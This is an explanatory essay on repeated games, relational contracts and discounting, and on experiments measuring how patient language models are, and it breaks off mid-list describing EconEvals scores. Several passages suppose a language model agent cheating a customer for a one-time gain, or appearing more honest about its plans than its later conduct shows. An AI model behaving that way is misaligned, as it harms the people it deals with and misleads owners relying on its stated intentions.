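# How AI agents trade present gains against future relationships

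## When is a relationship worth more than a quick gain?

People and firms that deal with each other repeatedly often choose between a gain now and a larger gain spread over later months. A supplier can cut corners on this month's order and keep the savings, but if the customer notices and leaves, the supplier loses the profit on every later order. Economists study such choices with the theory of repeated games, which models parties who meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier actions.

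Language model agents, which can buy, sell and negotiate for their owners, now face the same choice. Such an agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that someone has given a goal and the means to pursue it over several steps, for instance by setting prices or sending offers. Economists developed the theory of repeated games for people and firms. It shows what a calculating agent would do at each level of patience, which provides a benchmark for the experiments, but it doesn't predict what a language model will actually do.

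### The supplier's choice

Suppose an agent supplies a customer once a month and earns 10 each time. In any month it can save 40 by delivering poor quality, but the customer will find out on delivery and never order again. A lawsuit would cost the customer more than it could recover. The temptation is the one-time gain from letting a partner down, which here is 40.

Against the temptation stand the later months' profits. (This month's 10 drops out of the comparison, since the agent earns it either way.) A payoff next month usually counts for less than the same payoff today, and the discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a payoff one month from now has today. With δ = 0.9, next month's 10 counts as 9 and the following month's as 8.1. The whole future of the relationship is therefore worth

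10δ + 10δ² + 10δ³ + … = 10 × δ/(1−δ).

To see where the right-hand side comes from, call the sum V. One month from now the agent will collect 10 and have the same endless stream in front of it, so V = δ(10 + V), and solving for V gives the formula. Honest delivery pays when

δ/(1−δ) × 10 ≥ 40,

that is, when δ is at least 0.8.

We can get the same threshold more quickly by comparing cheating now with cheating next month. An agent that waits a month gives up 40 now, but next month it gets 10 in profit and can still take the 40. Waiting is worthwhile if 50δ ≥ 40, or δ ≥ 0.8, and if it is worthwhile this month, it is worthwhile every month. For a gain G from cheating and a monthly profit v, the threshold is G/(G + v).

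In a relationship, δ is the agent's patience multiplied by the continuation probability. Patience is how much the agent values a certain later payoff relative to the same payoff now. The continuation probability is the chance that the relationship lasts another month, since the customer could go bankrupt or change its product line. The table shows four cases.

| Patience | Monthly chance that the relationship ends | δ | Value of the future | Better choice |
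|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 10% | 0.882 | about 75 | deliver good quality |
| 0.98 | 25% | 0.735 | about 28 | take the 40 |
| 1.00 | 25% | 0.75 | 30 | take the 40 |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0.75 | 30 | take the 40 |

The agent is equally patient in the top two rows. It switches from honest to dishonest because the customer is less likely to stay, and it does so when the monthly chance of the relationship ending reaches about 18%. In the bottom two rows, a perfectly patient agent in an unstable relationship and an impatient agent in a permanent one have the same δ and cheat alike, so a single act of cheating doesn't show whether the cause was impatience or an unstable relationship. To infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, an experimenter has to vary the delay and the chance of ending separately.

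Some of the example's assumptions favor honesty. Suppose cheating cost the agent in the top row only half the value of its future with the customer, either because the customer catches poor quality half the time or because a replacement customer would bring in 5 a month. The agent would then stand to lose about 37 instead of 75, and it would cheat. An agent that can come back under a new name may have even less to lose. Gossip has the opposite effect. If two more customers on the same terms would hear of the poor delivery and leave as well, the agent in the second row would stand to lose about 83 instead of 28, and honesty would pay.

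The formula also assumes that each month of delay reduces a payoff's value by the same proportion, but people tend to give extra weight to immediate payoffs.

### When both sides can cheat

In the supplier example, only one party faces a temptation. The standard model for two is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. For example, each player might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more in that round by defecting, whether the partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). If both players reason this way, they get 1 each when they could have had 3.

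Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose each player follows Grim, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. A player who defects against Grim gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). With these numbers, the supplier's condition becomes δ/(1−δ) × 2 ≥ 2, so cooperation holds if δ ≥ 1/2. The threat to defect forever is credible because once both players are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone.

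Meeting that threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium at any δ, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 experimental papers, with 2,415 human subjects, and found that most people do not cooperate merely because an equilibrium allows it. Cooperation is high when it is also robust to doubt about what the partner will do.

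With the same payoffs, doubt about the partner raises the threshold for cooperation. Suppose a player thinks the partner is equally likely to play Grim or to always defect. Playing Grim then risks a 0 in the first round, and comparing the expected totals shows that the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If δ is 0.55, two players who trust each other can cooperate to their mutual benefit, but they would not start if each had this doubt about the other.

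In these experiments, a random draw after each round decides whether the game continues, so δ is the continuation probability. Its influence on people, known as the shadow of the future, depends heavily on experience. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often subjects cooperate in the opening round when the chance of continuing is 10.5% and when it is 89.5%. In subjects' first game, the cooperation rate rises only from about 49% at the lower chance to 62% at the higher. By their fifteenth game, it rises from about 20% to 81%. People seem to learn the value of a longer horizon by playing, and one-off tests of newcomers understate the effect. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* reports that below the threshold, where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, it falls to low levels as subjects gain experience.

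In theory, only the product of patience and continuation probability matters. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) produced the same discount rate in the laboratory by different methods, but their subjects did not treat the methods as equivalent. Subjects defected more and used Grim less when they expected longer interactions. So if a language model reacts differently to "payment is delayed" and "the customer may leave", that alone does not set it apart from humans.

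### A known last round

All of this depends on there being a future to lose. The simplest case without one comes from David Hume, and is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens on different days, one's today and the other's tomorrow. Each would gain if they harvested both fields together, but the farmer who gets help today has nothing to gain from returning it tomorrow. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, and, in Hume's words, "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security."

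Reasoning backwards from the final move like this is called backward induction, and it also applies to longer relationships. Suppose the supplier and its customer have a contract that is certain to end after twelve months. In month twelve the supplier has no later orders to protect, so it takes the 40. A customer who expects this will not order in month twelve. The supplier then has no later orders to protect in month eleven either, and the same argument applies to each earlier month, until the customer does not order at all. The Alignment Forum's page on the *Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the same reasoning to a game of 100 rounds, where it leads both players to defect from the first round. The argument still holds when the ending is uncertain if there is a date beyond which the relationship cannot continue, because the reasoning can start from that date.

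Philosophers and economists have challenged this conclusion in several ways. Its weak point is how much each side must know about the other. The customer has to be sure that the supplier is calculating, the supplier has to be sure that the customer is sure, and so on for as many steps as there are months. Suppose the customer keeps ordering until something goes wrong. A supplier with δ above 0.8 should then deliver good quality for eleven months and cheat in the twelfth, because each month of waiting adds another 10 and leaves the 40 available. Human behaviour looks more like this. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that subjects in finitely repeated games often cooperate far more in the first round than in the last. An agent that behaves well until the endgame (the last rounds of an interaction whose end is known) may therefore be reasoning quite well about a partner who does not think twelve steps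 ahead.

### Agreements that no court enforces

Economists call an agreement like the supplier's a relational contract, meaning an informal agreement that the parties keep because the future relationship is worth more to them than breaking it. The idea draws heavily on fieldwork. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from six law firms and 43 companies, nearly all with plants in Wisconsin. He found that many of the interviewees paid little attention to contract law.

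One packaging manufacturer audited its orders and found that 75% of those it checked in 1953 had no agreed terms or no binding contract, as did 59.5% in 1956. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancelling orders expected to be free to do so, paying at most the seller's major expenses, although they would legally have owed the seller's lost profit too. When a dispute arose, people telephoned each other. One purchasing agent said that nobody who hoped for further business would "read legalistic contract clauses" at the other side.

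Several of Macaulay's explanations for why this works fit the supplier's calculation. Sellers want repeat orders, and some industrial buyers sent their suppliers graded report cards. Word of bad conduct spread to other possible customers through trade associations and country clubs. But he also described motives that don't obviously belong in that calculation. His respondents widely accepted that one does not back out of a deal. Salesmen disliked facing angry customers, and some had known the same purchasing agent for 25 years. Macaulay called the study preliminary and warned of sampling bias, so his percentages may not hold for business in general. The study also doesn't establish how much of the honesty he saw came from calculation and how much from norms and personal ties, and the same uncertainty will apply to any agent that learned from human text.

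Ian Macneil, a law professor, treated norms as the basis of exchange. In *Essays on the Nature of Contract*, Macneil (1979) imagined a hunter and a potato farmer who trade meat for potatoes, and pointed out that without some shared social structure nothing would stop either of them from robbing the other. Custom, kinship, law and mutual dependence make the exchange possible before anyone has agreed a price. Elsewhere he listed norms that he thought common to all contracts, including reciprocity, flexibility and solidarity between the parties. These norms matter in practice because no agreement covers every case. When a machine arrives late because of an unforeseen strike, the parties settle the matter by what people in their trade regard as decent. Macaulay also observed that industry customs fill the gaps in written agreements.

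Economists leave the norms aside and ask when an agreement enforces itself. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, consider a buyer who promises a bonus for good work that both sides can recognise but neither could prove to a judge. The buyer can refuse to pay, and the seller can break its side too. For the agreement to hold, the two parties' combined temptations to break it must not exceed 1/r times the surplus that the relationship creates each period beyond their best alternative, where r is the interest rate per period. This is the supplier's inequality again, since 1/r equals δ/(1−δ); at δ = 0.8 both are 4. The temptations and the surplus can be pooled because a fixed payment can always shift money to whichever side has too little to lose. The parties in the model live either forever or until a random date that ends the relationship for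 both, and the second case is how the continuation probability enters δ.

Access to an ordinary market after a breach can improve each party's best alternative, so each loses less by breaking the agreement. Even a mediocre market can therefore make a better informal arrangement impossible. Ownership also affects the temptation to break a promise. A company that owns the workshop can refuse to pay the bonus and keep the goods, so it gains the whole bonus by breaking its promise. If the supplier owns the workshop, the company still has to buy the goods at a bargained price, so it gains less by refusing. The same promise between the same people, with the same δ, can therefore hold under one form of ownership and fail under the other.

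Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) generalized this reasoning. In his model, pay has a fixed part, which the employer is legally required to pay, and a discretionary part, which depends on performance and which either side can refuse. The value of the future relationship limits how much the discretionary part can vary between good and bad results. When the employer cannot observe effort directly, the best scheme under that limit uses two levels of pay, the highest and the lowest that the parties can credibly promise.

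These models mostly assume that both sides know what the relationship is worth. Halac (2012) studies what happens when they do not. How far a promise can be trusted depends on what its maker would lose by breaking it, so a customer who does not know whether the supplier values the account at 10 a month or at 2 cannot tell which promises to believe. When the other side is a software agent, the customer may not know whether it takes next month into account at all.

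### How a language model agent is made and instructed

Unlike the agent in the supplier example, a language model has no discount factor written into it, so any weight it gives the future must come from its training or the text in its context.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that this text includes both economics textbooks and accounts of how people really behave, so a model may have learned both the theory of Grim and many stories of human impatience. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, reward outputs that human evaluators would rate highly or that fit a set of written principles, or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward on a task.

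After that, the developer usually leaves the model's internal numbers unchanged, and any further influence on its behavior comes from the text it receives. The company that deploys the agent writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins and that the other party generally cannot see. The model then receives the conversation itself, including the partner's messages and the record of earlier rounds. An agent that has dealt with a customer for six months can use that history only if the text includes the record or a summary of it.

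A student in a laboratory experiment takes the winnings home, but in most experiments with language models the payoff is only a number in a prompt, and nothing happens to the model whether it ends with 40 or 400. When a company deploys an agent, the money is real but belongs to the agent's owner. A model's "patience" is therefore shorthand for a pattern in its choices, such as the δ at which it switches from cheating customers to serving them. That pattern may not match what the owner would want.

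Hadfield and Koh quote an instruction that an AI agent might one day receive, to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Taken literally, this gives the agent no reason to keep a supplier's goodwill past the deadline, although the owner may well hope to stay in business. The owner could add instructions about goodwill and refunds but would still not cover every case. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to incomplete contracts in economics, because designers cannot write down everything they want rewarded and so cannot be sure what the agent is optimising. Custom fills such gaps between people, but a language model has to fill them from its training, and nobody has checked in advance whether the result matches the owner's interests.

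Even an agent with the right goal has to look far enough ahead. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) assumes that each agent has a discount factor and asks what kind of reasoning would let it act on that factor. The agent has to infer the partner's strategy and compare whole plans, including what the partner will do after a betrayal. Predicting the partner's next move and choosing the best reply is not enough, because in the prisoner's dilemma above the best reply in a single round is always to defect. An agent that reasons this way defects at δ = 0.99 just as it does at δ = 0.1. Kang tested Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games, both unaided and with each kind of reasoning, and the results matched the theory.

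Kang also argues that language models choose more like noisy samplers than exact maximisers. If so, a model that responds to the future should deliver good quality more often as δ rises in the supplier's game, with the steepest change somewhere near 0.8, rather than switch from cheating to honesty at exactly that point.

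## What would coherent time preferences look like?

If an agent discounts at a constant rate, as the supplier's formula assumes, an experimenter can measure its δ in one setting and use it to predict what the agent will do in another. People mostly don't discount that way. Some of their departures from a constant rate would lead an agent to break promises it had planned to keep, while others are reasonable responses to risk.

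### Three ways to discount

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the standard model, exponential discounting, in 1937. It gives a payoff t periods away the weight δ^t. Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of payoffs weighted this way, as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue recall in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002). Economists adopted the model anyway, largely because it was simple and looked like the compound interest formula.

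The model's main advantage is consistency. Suppose that in month t an agent compares a payoff due in month s with another due τ months later. The weights are δ^(s−t) and δ^(s+τ−t), and the ratio of the second to the first is δ^τ. This ratio doesn't depend on t, so the agent ranks the two payoffs the same way a year ahead and on the day itself. Robert Strotz made this point in the 1950s. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, add the converse, that if a payoff's weight depends only on how far away it is, exponential discounting is the only kind that never reverses a plan merely because time passes.

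In 1981 Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want later in place of $15 now. Each answer is an indifference point, the later amount that a person values as much as the $15 now. The median answers were $20 for a wait of one month, $50 for one year and $100 for ten years. With continuous compounding, these answers correspond to annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, so no single δ fits all three.

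A curve that is steep for short delays and shallow for long ones fits better. The psychologist James Mazur, who worked with pigeons, described it in 1987 with the formula

V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is the amount, D the delay and k the steepness. This is hyperbolic discounting, and according to the psychiatrist George Ainslie, scores of experiments have found the pattern.

If k = 1 per year, a payoff of 100 in two years is worth 33 today, so the agent prefers 50 now. If both payoffs are four years further away, the 50 is worth 10 and the 100 is worth 14.3, so the agent prefers to wait for the 100. As the dates approach, the two payoffs become equal at 25 when the 50 is one year away, and after that the agent prefers the 50. Cohen and colleagues quote David Hume's 1738 description of this preference reversal, in which, on nearer approach, "a new inclination to the present good springs up".

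Economists often use a simpler version called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson popularized in 1997. It gives payoffs in successive periods the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. When β is below 1, the agent has a present bias, meaning it gives the current period extra weight over all later ones, but it discounts exponentially among those later periods. In the table, all three kinds of agent value a payoff one year away at half its amount, but only the exponential agent ranks the 50 and the 100 the same way at both distances.

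| Payoff | Exponential (δ = 0.5) | Hyperbolic (k = 1) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.625, δ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 now | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 in two years | 25 | 33.3 | 40 |
| 50 in four years | 3.1 | 10 | 12.8 |
| 100 in six years | 1.6 | 14.3 | 16.4 |

Two other regularities fit none of these formulas when the payoffs are sums of money, because the formulas depend only on the delay. People discount large amounts less steeply than small ones, which is called the magnitude effect. In another version of Thaler's questions, $15 now matched $60 in a year, but $3,000 now matched only $4,000 in a year. A fixed cost of waiting would explain this, since it is a smaller share of a large reward. People also discount gains more steeply than losses, which is called the sign effect. Someone who demands a large premium to wait for a prize may pay very little extra to postpone a fine.

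### A supplier that plans to be honest next month

Suppose the supplier has a δ of 0.882, as in the top row of the earlier table, and a present bias of β = 0.5. The bias reduces the value of the account's future from about 75 to about 37, which is less than the temptation of 40, so the supplier cheats today.

Today, the same agent plans to be honest when next month's temptation comes. Next month's 40 and the profits that would follow it are both still in the future, so the agent compares βδ × 40 with βδ × 75. The β cancels, and honesty is worth more. But if the agent gets through this month without cheating, next month's 40 becomes immediate and the agent takes it. Asking such an agent about its plans would therefore make it seem more honest than it is.

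An agent that foresees this problem may want to restrict its future choices, for example by signing a contract today that fines it for poor quality from next month on. An exponential discounter has no use for such restrictions, but some people do accept them. *Teamwork as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Fahn and Hakenes, 2017) cites a field experiment in which more than a quarter of a Philippine bank's customers chose an option that restricted access to their own savings.

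Foresight can also make matters worse. Suppose β is 0.7. If the supplier expects to stay honest from next month on, the future is worth about 52 and it delivers good quality. If it expects to cheat next month, waiting brings it only next month's profit and the gain from cheating then, together worth 0.7 × 0.882 × 50, or about 31, so it cheats now for 40. The agent's honesty therefore depends on whether it trusts itself to stay honest later, a problem that Ainslie considers fundamental in humans. An exponential supplier doesn't have this problem, because both comparisons give it the same threshold of 0.8.

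Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, analyzed games in which all the players are biased in this way. They combine β and δ into an effective discount factor, βδ/(1 − δ + βδ), the constant factor that would give an endless stream of equal payments the same value. For the supplier with β = 0.5, it is 0.79, just short of the required 0.8. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, the same β raises the δ required for Grim from 1/2 to 2/3.

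Chade and colleagues proved that unbiased players with that effective factor can reach every equilibrium payoff that biased players can. Reducing the bias or raising δ never shrinks the range of possible payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, but it does in some other games. This is surprising because, in the standard theory, more patience can only help.

Present bias doesn't rule out cooperation. Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone, and Bernergård (2011), in *Folk Theorems for Present-Biased Players*, extended these results to biased players. In a class of games that includes firms competing over output, Obara and Park (2015), in *Repeated Games with General Discounting*, found that the best equilibrium for present-biased players is still to do the same thing every period, but the harshest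 credible punishment may have to run in cycles.

A stronger present bias can make an informal agreement easier to keep. Fahn and Hakenes model two people whose work takes effort now and pays off one period later. Working alone, each does less than they had earlier wanted to. They can instead form a team, share the proceeds and promise each other to work harder, with the team breaking up if either slacks. A more biased person loses more from a break-up because they would get less done alone. For the team to sustain the effort its members had wanted in advance, δ must be at least 0.96 when β is 0.8, but only 0.86 when β is 0.5. The requirement rises again when β falls below roughly 0.36. An agent that cooperates for a long time may therefore still be strongly present-biased.

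A partner can also exploit the bias if the agent doesn't know about it. In *Relational Contracts With Present-Biased Preferences*, Buckenmaier, Englmaier and Fahn consider an employer who offers such an agent two contracts in every period. The agent always picks the first but wrongly expects to pick the second later, and this expectation makes it work harder now. In *Long-Term Employment Relations When Agents are Present Biased*, Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz show that an employer can use such a menu to leave the worker worse off than if they had turned the job down.

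### When a hyperbolic curve is not a bias

Risk is a more innocent explanation for steep early discounting. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for every reason to care less about a later payoff, including risk, and "time preference" only for the wish to have the benefit itself sooner. The supplier's δ also covers all of these reasons. They quote John Rae, who wrote in 1834 that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals" and attributed this to the dangers of their work.

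*Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) explains that the risk of never receiving a payoff lowers its value in proportion, so the curve of survival chances is also a discount curve. If a relationship has a constant risk λ of ending per unit of time (a constant hazard rate), its chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), so an agent that knows λ discounts exponentially.

A supplier with a new customer does not know λ. In 1998 Peter Sozou, an evolutionary theorist, asked what happens if the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k. The expected chance of survival is then the average of e^(−λt) over those beliefs:

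∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is the hyperbolic formula, derived without assuming impatience. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that in Sozou's account, a large k means the agent expects a lot of risk.

The curve flattens because some customers are much more loyal than others, and those who remain after a year or more are mostly the loyal ones. Suppose the hazard rate averages 10% a month. A supplier that knew only this average would give a customer a 29% chance of still being there after two years, compared with 9% if it knew the rate was exactly 10% for every customer.

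Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, noticed a limit to this explanation. Economists use "hyperbolic discounting" both for a comparison between separate choices, some near and some distant, and for a change of mind about one choice as time passes. Sozou's model produces the first but predicts the opposite of the second. Suppose the earlier agent, which has k = 1 per year and prefers 100 in six years to 50 in four, discounts only because of unknown risk. Four years later both offers are still open, which is evidence that the hazard is low, and the agent's estimate of it has fallen from 1 to 1/5 per year. The 100, now two years off, is worth 100/(1 + 2/5), or about 71, which is more than the 50 available immediately, so the agent sticks to its plan.

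An experimenter can't tell this agent from a biased one by asking separate questions about new offers, because both produce the same curve. The experimenter has to follow one offer through time, or state the risk so that the agent doesn't have to infer it.

Even a preference reversal can be sensible. Dasgupta and Maskin imagine a blackbird that can watch only one bush. Blackberries are worth more than raspberries but probably ripen later, and part of their appeal is that they might ripen early. The chance of early ripening shrinks each day the fruit stays unripe, and this loss is greater for the more valuable fruit, so at some point the bird does better to switch to the raspberries. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution shaped animals' urges for this kind of uncertainty, and that the same urges mislead animals when rewards arrive on fixed dates.

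Dasgupta and Maskin find support for their explanation in experiments from the 1970s, in which pigeons could peck a key that blocked any later switch to the smaller, sooner reward. Few birds used the key often in the early rounds, and most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched. The explanation fits the pigeons well, but they are only one species, and Dasgupta and Maskin say a proper test would have to examine the decisions each species normally faces.

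### Tests of coherence

It is always possible to fit a δ or a k to a set of choices, even random ones. To justify talk of a time preference, an agent should pass these tests:

- More money or a shorter wait never makes an option less attractive. An agent that takes 100 in two years over 50 now should also take 110 in two years, or 100 in one year.
- The agent gives the same answer when the question comes again, apart from some wavering near the indifference point.
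- The order of the options makes no difference, and neither does a change of wording that leaves the facts alone, such as "12 months" for "one year".
- The same parameters account for its choices in different tasks. If an exponential agent is indifferent between 98 now and 100 next month, its patience is 0.98 a month. As the supplier, it should then start to cheat when the monthly chance of the relationship ending passes about 18%.
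- It responds to a stated continuation probability, cooperating more when the relationship is more likely to last.

An agent can be coherent in this sense without discounting exponentially. A present-biased agent can pass every test, as long as the experimenter's model includes a present-bias parameter (β) as well as a discount factor (δ).

Repetition matters because inconsistency can look like present bias. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, model borrowers who draw a new discount factor at random each period and plan for this. Their preferences are consistent over time, yet lenders offer them contracts much like those for present-biased borrowers, with worse terms for spending early. One way to tell random variation from present bias is by the direction of the reversals, since random variation should also produce some switches towards the later reward,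 whereas present bias produces switches only towards the sooner one.

The wording test could use pairs of prompts about money and delay, built like the pairs in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). The two prompts in each of that paper's pairs describe the same management decision but differ in one element that should not matter. In one pair, both prompts ask what share of a budget to allocate, but one of them begins by asking whether the share should exceed an arbitrary figure, such as 87%. The researchers ran 30,000 such tests and found each of 30 known human biases in at least some of 20 language models.

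Using the same parameters across tasks is the hardest requirement to meet, and people often fail it. Frederick and colleagues report "spectacular variation" in measured discount rates, both between and within studies. Cohen and colleagues find that measures of time preference and self-control nearly always explain less than 5% of the differences between people in real decisions that involve delay. People may not use a discount function at all. *Money Earlier or Later?* (Ericson, White and colleagues, 2015) found that simple rules that weigh the absolute and percentage differences between options predicted choices between sums of money better than discount functions did.

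So a language model that seems patient about money but impatient as a supplier would be no less coherent than many people, though its owner still couldn't use its answers in one task to predict its behavior in the other. Failing the first test is more serious. If an agent regularly accepts 100 and then turns down 110 on the same terms, it has no preference to measure.

### Money and interest rates

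More than 60% of the discounting studies that Cohen and colleagues surveyed asked people to choose between money sooner and money later. Such choices reveal patience only if people spend the money when they receive it, and mostly they don't. Suppose anyone can borrow or save at 5% a year, and the offer is 100 now or 110 in a year. A patient person takes the 110. An impatient person should take it too, because she can borrow nearly 105 against it and spend that today. Both choose the 110 because it returns more than the 5% market rate, so the choice doesn't show how patient either of them is.

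Real people can't always borrow so easily, so their answers probably reflect interest rates, time preferences and much else. Experimenters can measure time preferences more directly by offering something people consume on the spot, such as a spoonful of ice cream now or two later.

Nobody can do that with a language model, and in most experiments nobody pays the model either. Its training data also includes a great deal about interest rates. A model that discounts every sum at 5% a year would look like an ideal exponential agent, and its answers might stay the same when the questions are repeated or reworded, but they could still come entirely from what it learned about finance in training. One check is to state a different interest rate in the prompt and see whether the model's discount rate changes to match.

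However, interest rates can explain only mild discounting. A patience of 0.98 a month is equivalent to an interest rate of about 27% a year. At 0.75 a month, an agent would want more than thirty times as much money to wait a year, far more than it could earn at any ordinary bank rate.

An owner would also want an agent to discount the owner's money at roughly the going interest rate. At 5% a year, the monthly discount factor is above 0.99, and the supplier should stay honest unless the relationship has at least about a 20% chance of ending each month. If a model uses that rate when answering questions about money but still cheats a customer who is almost certain to stay, it isn't applying what it knows about interest to the relationship.

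## Do language models prefer money now or money later?

The most direct way to measure a language model's patience is to offer it a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later, and raise the later sum until its choice changes. In 2023 this method gave discount rates above 100% a year for OpenAI's GPT-4, but by early 2026 it gave rates between about 4% and 11% for sixteen newer models. The models had improved, but the researchers had also changed the question, so better models may not explain the whole drop.

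### The first tests

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) examined whether models could stand in for people in market research. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer as a survey participant paid in tokens, and offered a choice between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number one to 36 months after that. The increase amounted to annual interest of 5% to 200%. Even the sooner payment was a month away, so a bias towards the present could not explain a refusal to wait.

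GPT-3.5 took the later payment about 22% of the time, and that share hardly changed as the interest rose from 5% to 200%. For a three-year wait, it accepted 27,000 tokens about as often as 1,157. Only the length of the wait made a difference, unless both payments fell on the same date, in which case the amounts affected the choice. Goli and Singh call this a lexicographic preference, after the way a dictionary orders words, because the date comes first and the amount only breaks ties. The label doesn't quite fit, since a strictly lexicographic chooser would never have taken the later payment. But no discount rate can describe GPT-3.5's answers, because there was no later amount at which it switched.

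GPT-4 did respond to interest, so Goli and Singh could estimate a rate for it. They assumed that it takes the sooner payment with probability

V₁^(1/μ) / (V₁^(1/μ) + V₂^(1/μ)),

where V₁ and V₂ are the discounted values of the sooner and later payments and μ measures noise. When μ is close to zero the more valuable payment always wins, and when μ is very large the choice is a coin toss. The discount rates that best fitted GPT-4's choices were roughly 170% to 220% a year. At 200%, a token a year from now is worth a third of a token today. With US dollars and English prompts the estimate was 119%, compared with 4% to 30% in earlier studies of people.

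Asking GPT-4 to think step by step before choosing raised the share of later choices from 16% to 34.5% and lowered the estimated rates to roughly 120% to 150%. The language of the prompt also mattered. Given identical offers and no step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 took the later payment 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian. Its estimated rates were somewhat lower in languages such as German and Mandarin, which let speakers describe the future in the present tense. Some economists have found that speakers of such languages save more, and Goli and Singh suggest that the models picked up a real difference between populations. They may be right, but the ranking of the 22 languages changed a great deal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and again when GPT-4 had to explain itself, so an owner who translated a prompt could not have predicted the result.

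Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, offered nine models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a sum from $0 to $1,000 now. Before estimating anything, they checked that each model valued the $1,000 less as the delay grew and preferred some money to none. Six of the nine failed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 sometimes chose $0 now over $1,000 later, which looks more like a reaction to the word "now" than impatience.

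The three models that passed were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, and all discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment with a similar design. Ross and colleagues fitted only a hyperbolic curve to the answers, so they measured how steep the discounting was but did not test whether another curve would fit better.

### A hyperbolic curve in GPT-4o

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the shapes of discount curves, which show how much weight a model gives to money at each delay. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 one to 60 months later, answering only "A" or "B". For each delay, they fitted a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that shows how the chance of choosing the later sum rises with its size. The indifference point is the later sum at which the model is equally likely to choose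 either option. Dividing $1,000 by that sum gives the weight of money at that delay.

For OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, a hyperbolic function fit this curve closely and an exponential one fit it poorly. As models got larger, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse. Mazeika and colleagues call this highly significant because it implies that larger models "place considerable weight on future value".

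That conclusion doesn't follow, because a hyperbolic fit describes how the discount rate changes with delay, not how high the rate is. With k = 1 per month, a hyperbolic agent values a payment five years away at 1/61 of its amount, or less than 2%. An exponential agent that discounts at 5% a year values the same payment at 78%. The inference works only if the two curves start out equally steep. An exponential agent that also halved a payment's value in the first month would value one five years away at almost nothing. To show that GPT-4o is patient, one would have to look at the indifference points.

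The finding about size also has problems. Mazeika and colleagues excluded from their main analysis any model whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so the trend applies only to models that answered consistently. They judged the fit by mean absolute error, which shows which of two curves fits better but not whether the difference is larger than the noise in the answers. It doesn't rule out other curves, such as quasi-hyperbolic discounting or a fixed cost of waiting, which could fit better than the exponential too. Mild discounting is hard to detect when offers range from $500 to $30,000. At 5% a year, the indifference point after one month would be $1,004.

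A model could also produce a human-looking curve by copying human results. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a conversation in which somebody asks a model how it chose its switching point between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller sums sooner. The model replied that the question was a classic experiment and that it had used a discount rate "commonly observed in such experiments". A model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of how it reached that answer, but the reply does show that the model had the human results available to copy.

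### EconEvals

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest measurement so far, covering 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model had to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and explain its reasoning. The larger sum rose in small steps, for example ten cents for the one-month delay. Each question appeared 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order, for a total of 4,800 answers per model.

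Fish and colleagues reduce these answers to three scores:

- The litmus score is the annual interest rate that best matches the model's choices. An agent with a fixed rate would take the $100 until the later sum reached some cutoff and would wait for anything larger, so a graph of its choices would be a single step. The litmus score is the rate whose step lies closest to the model's actual graph.
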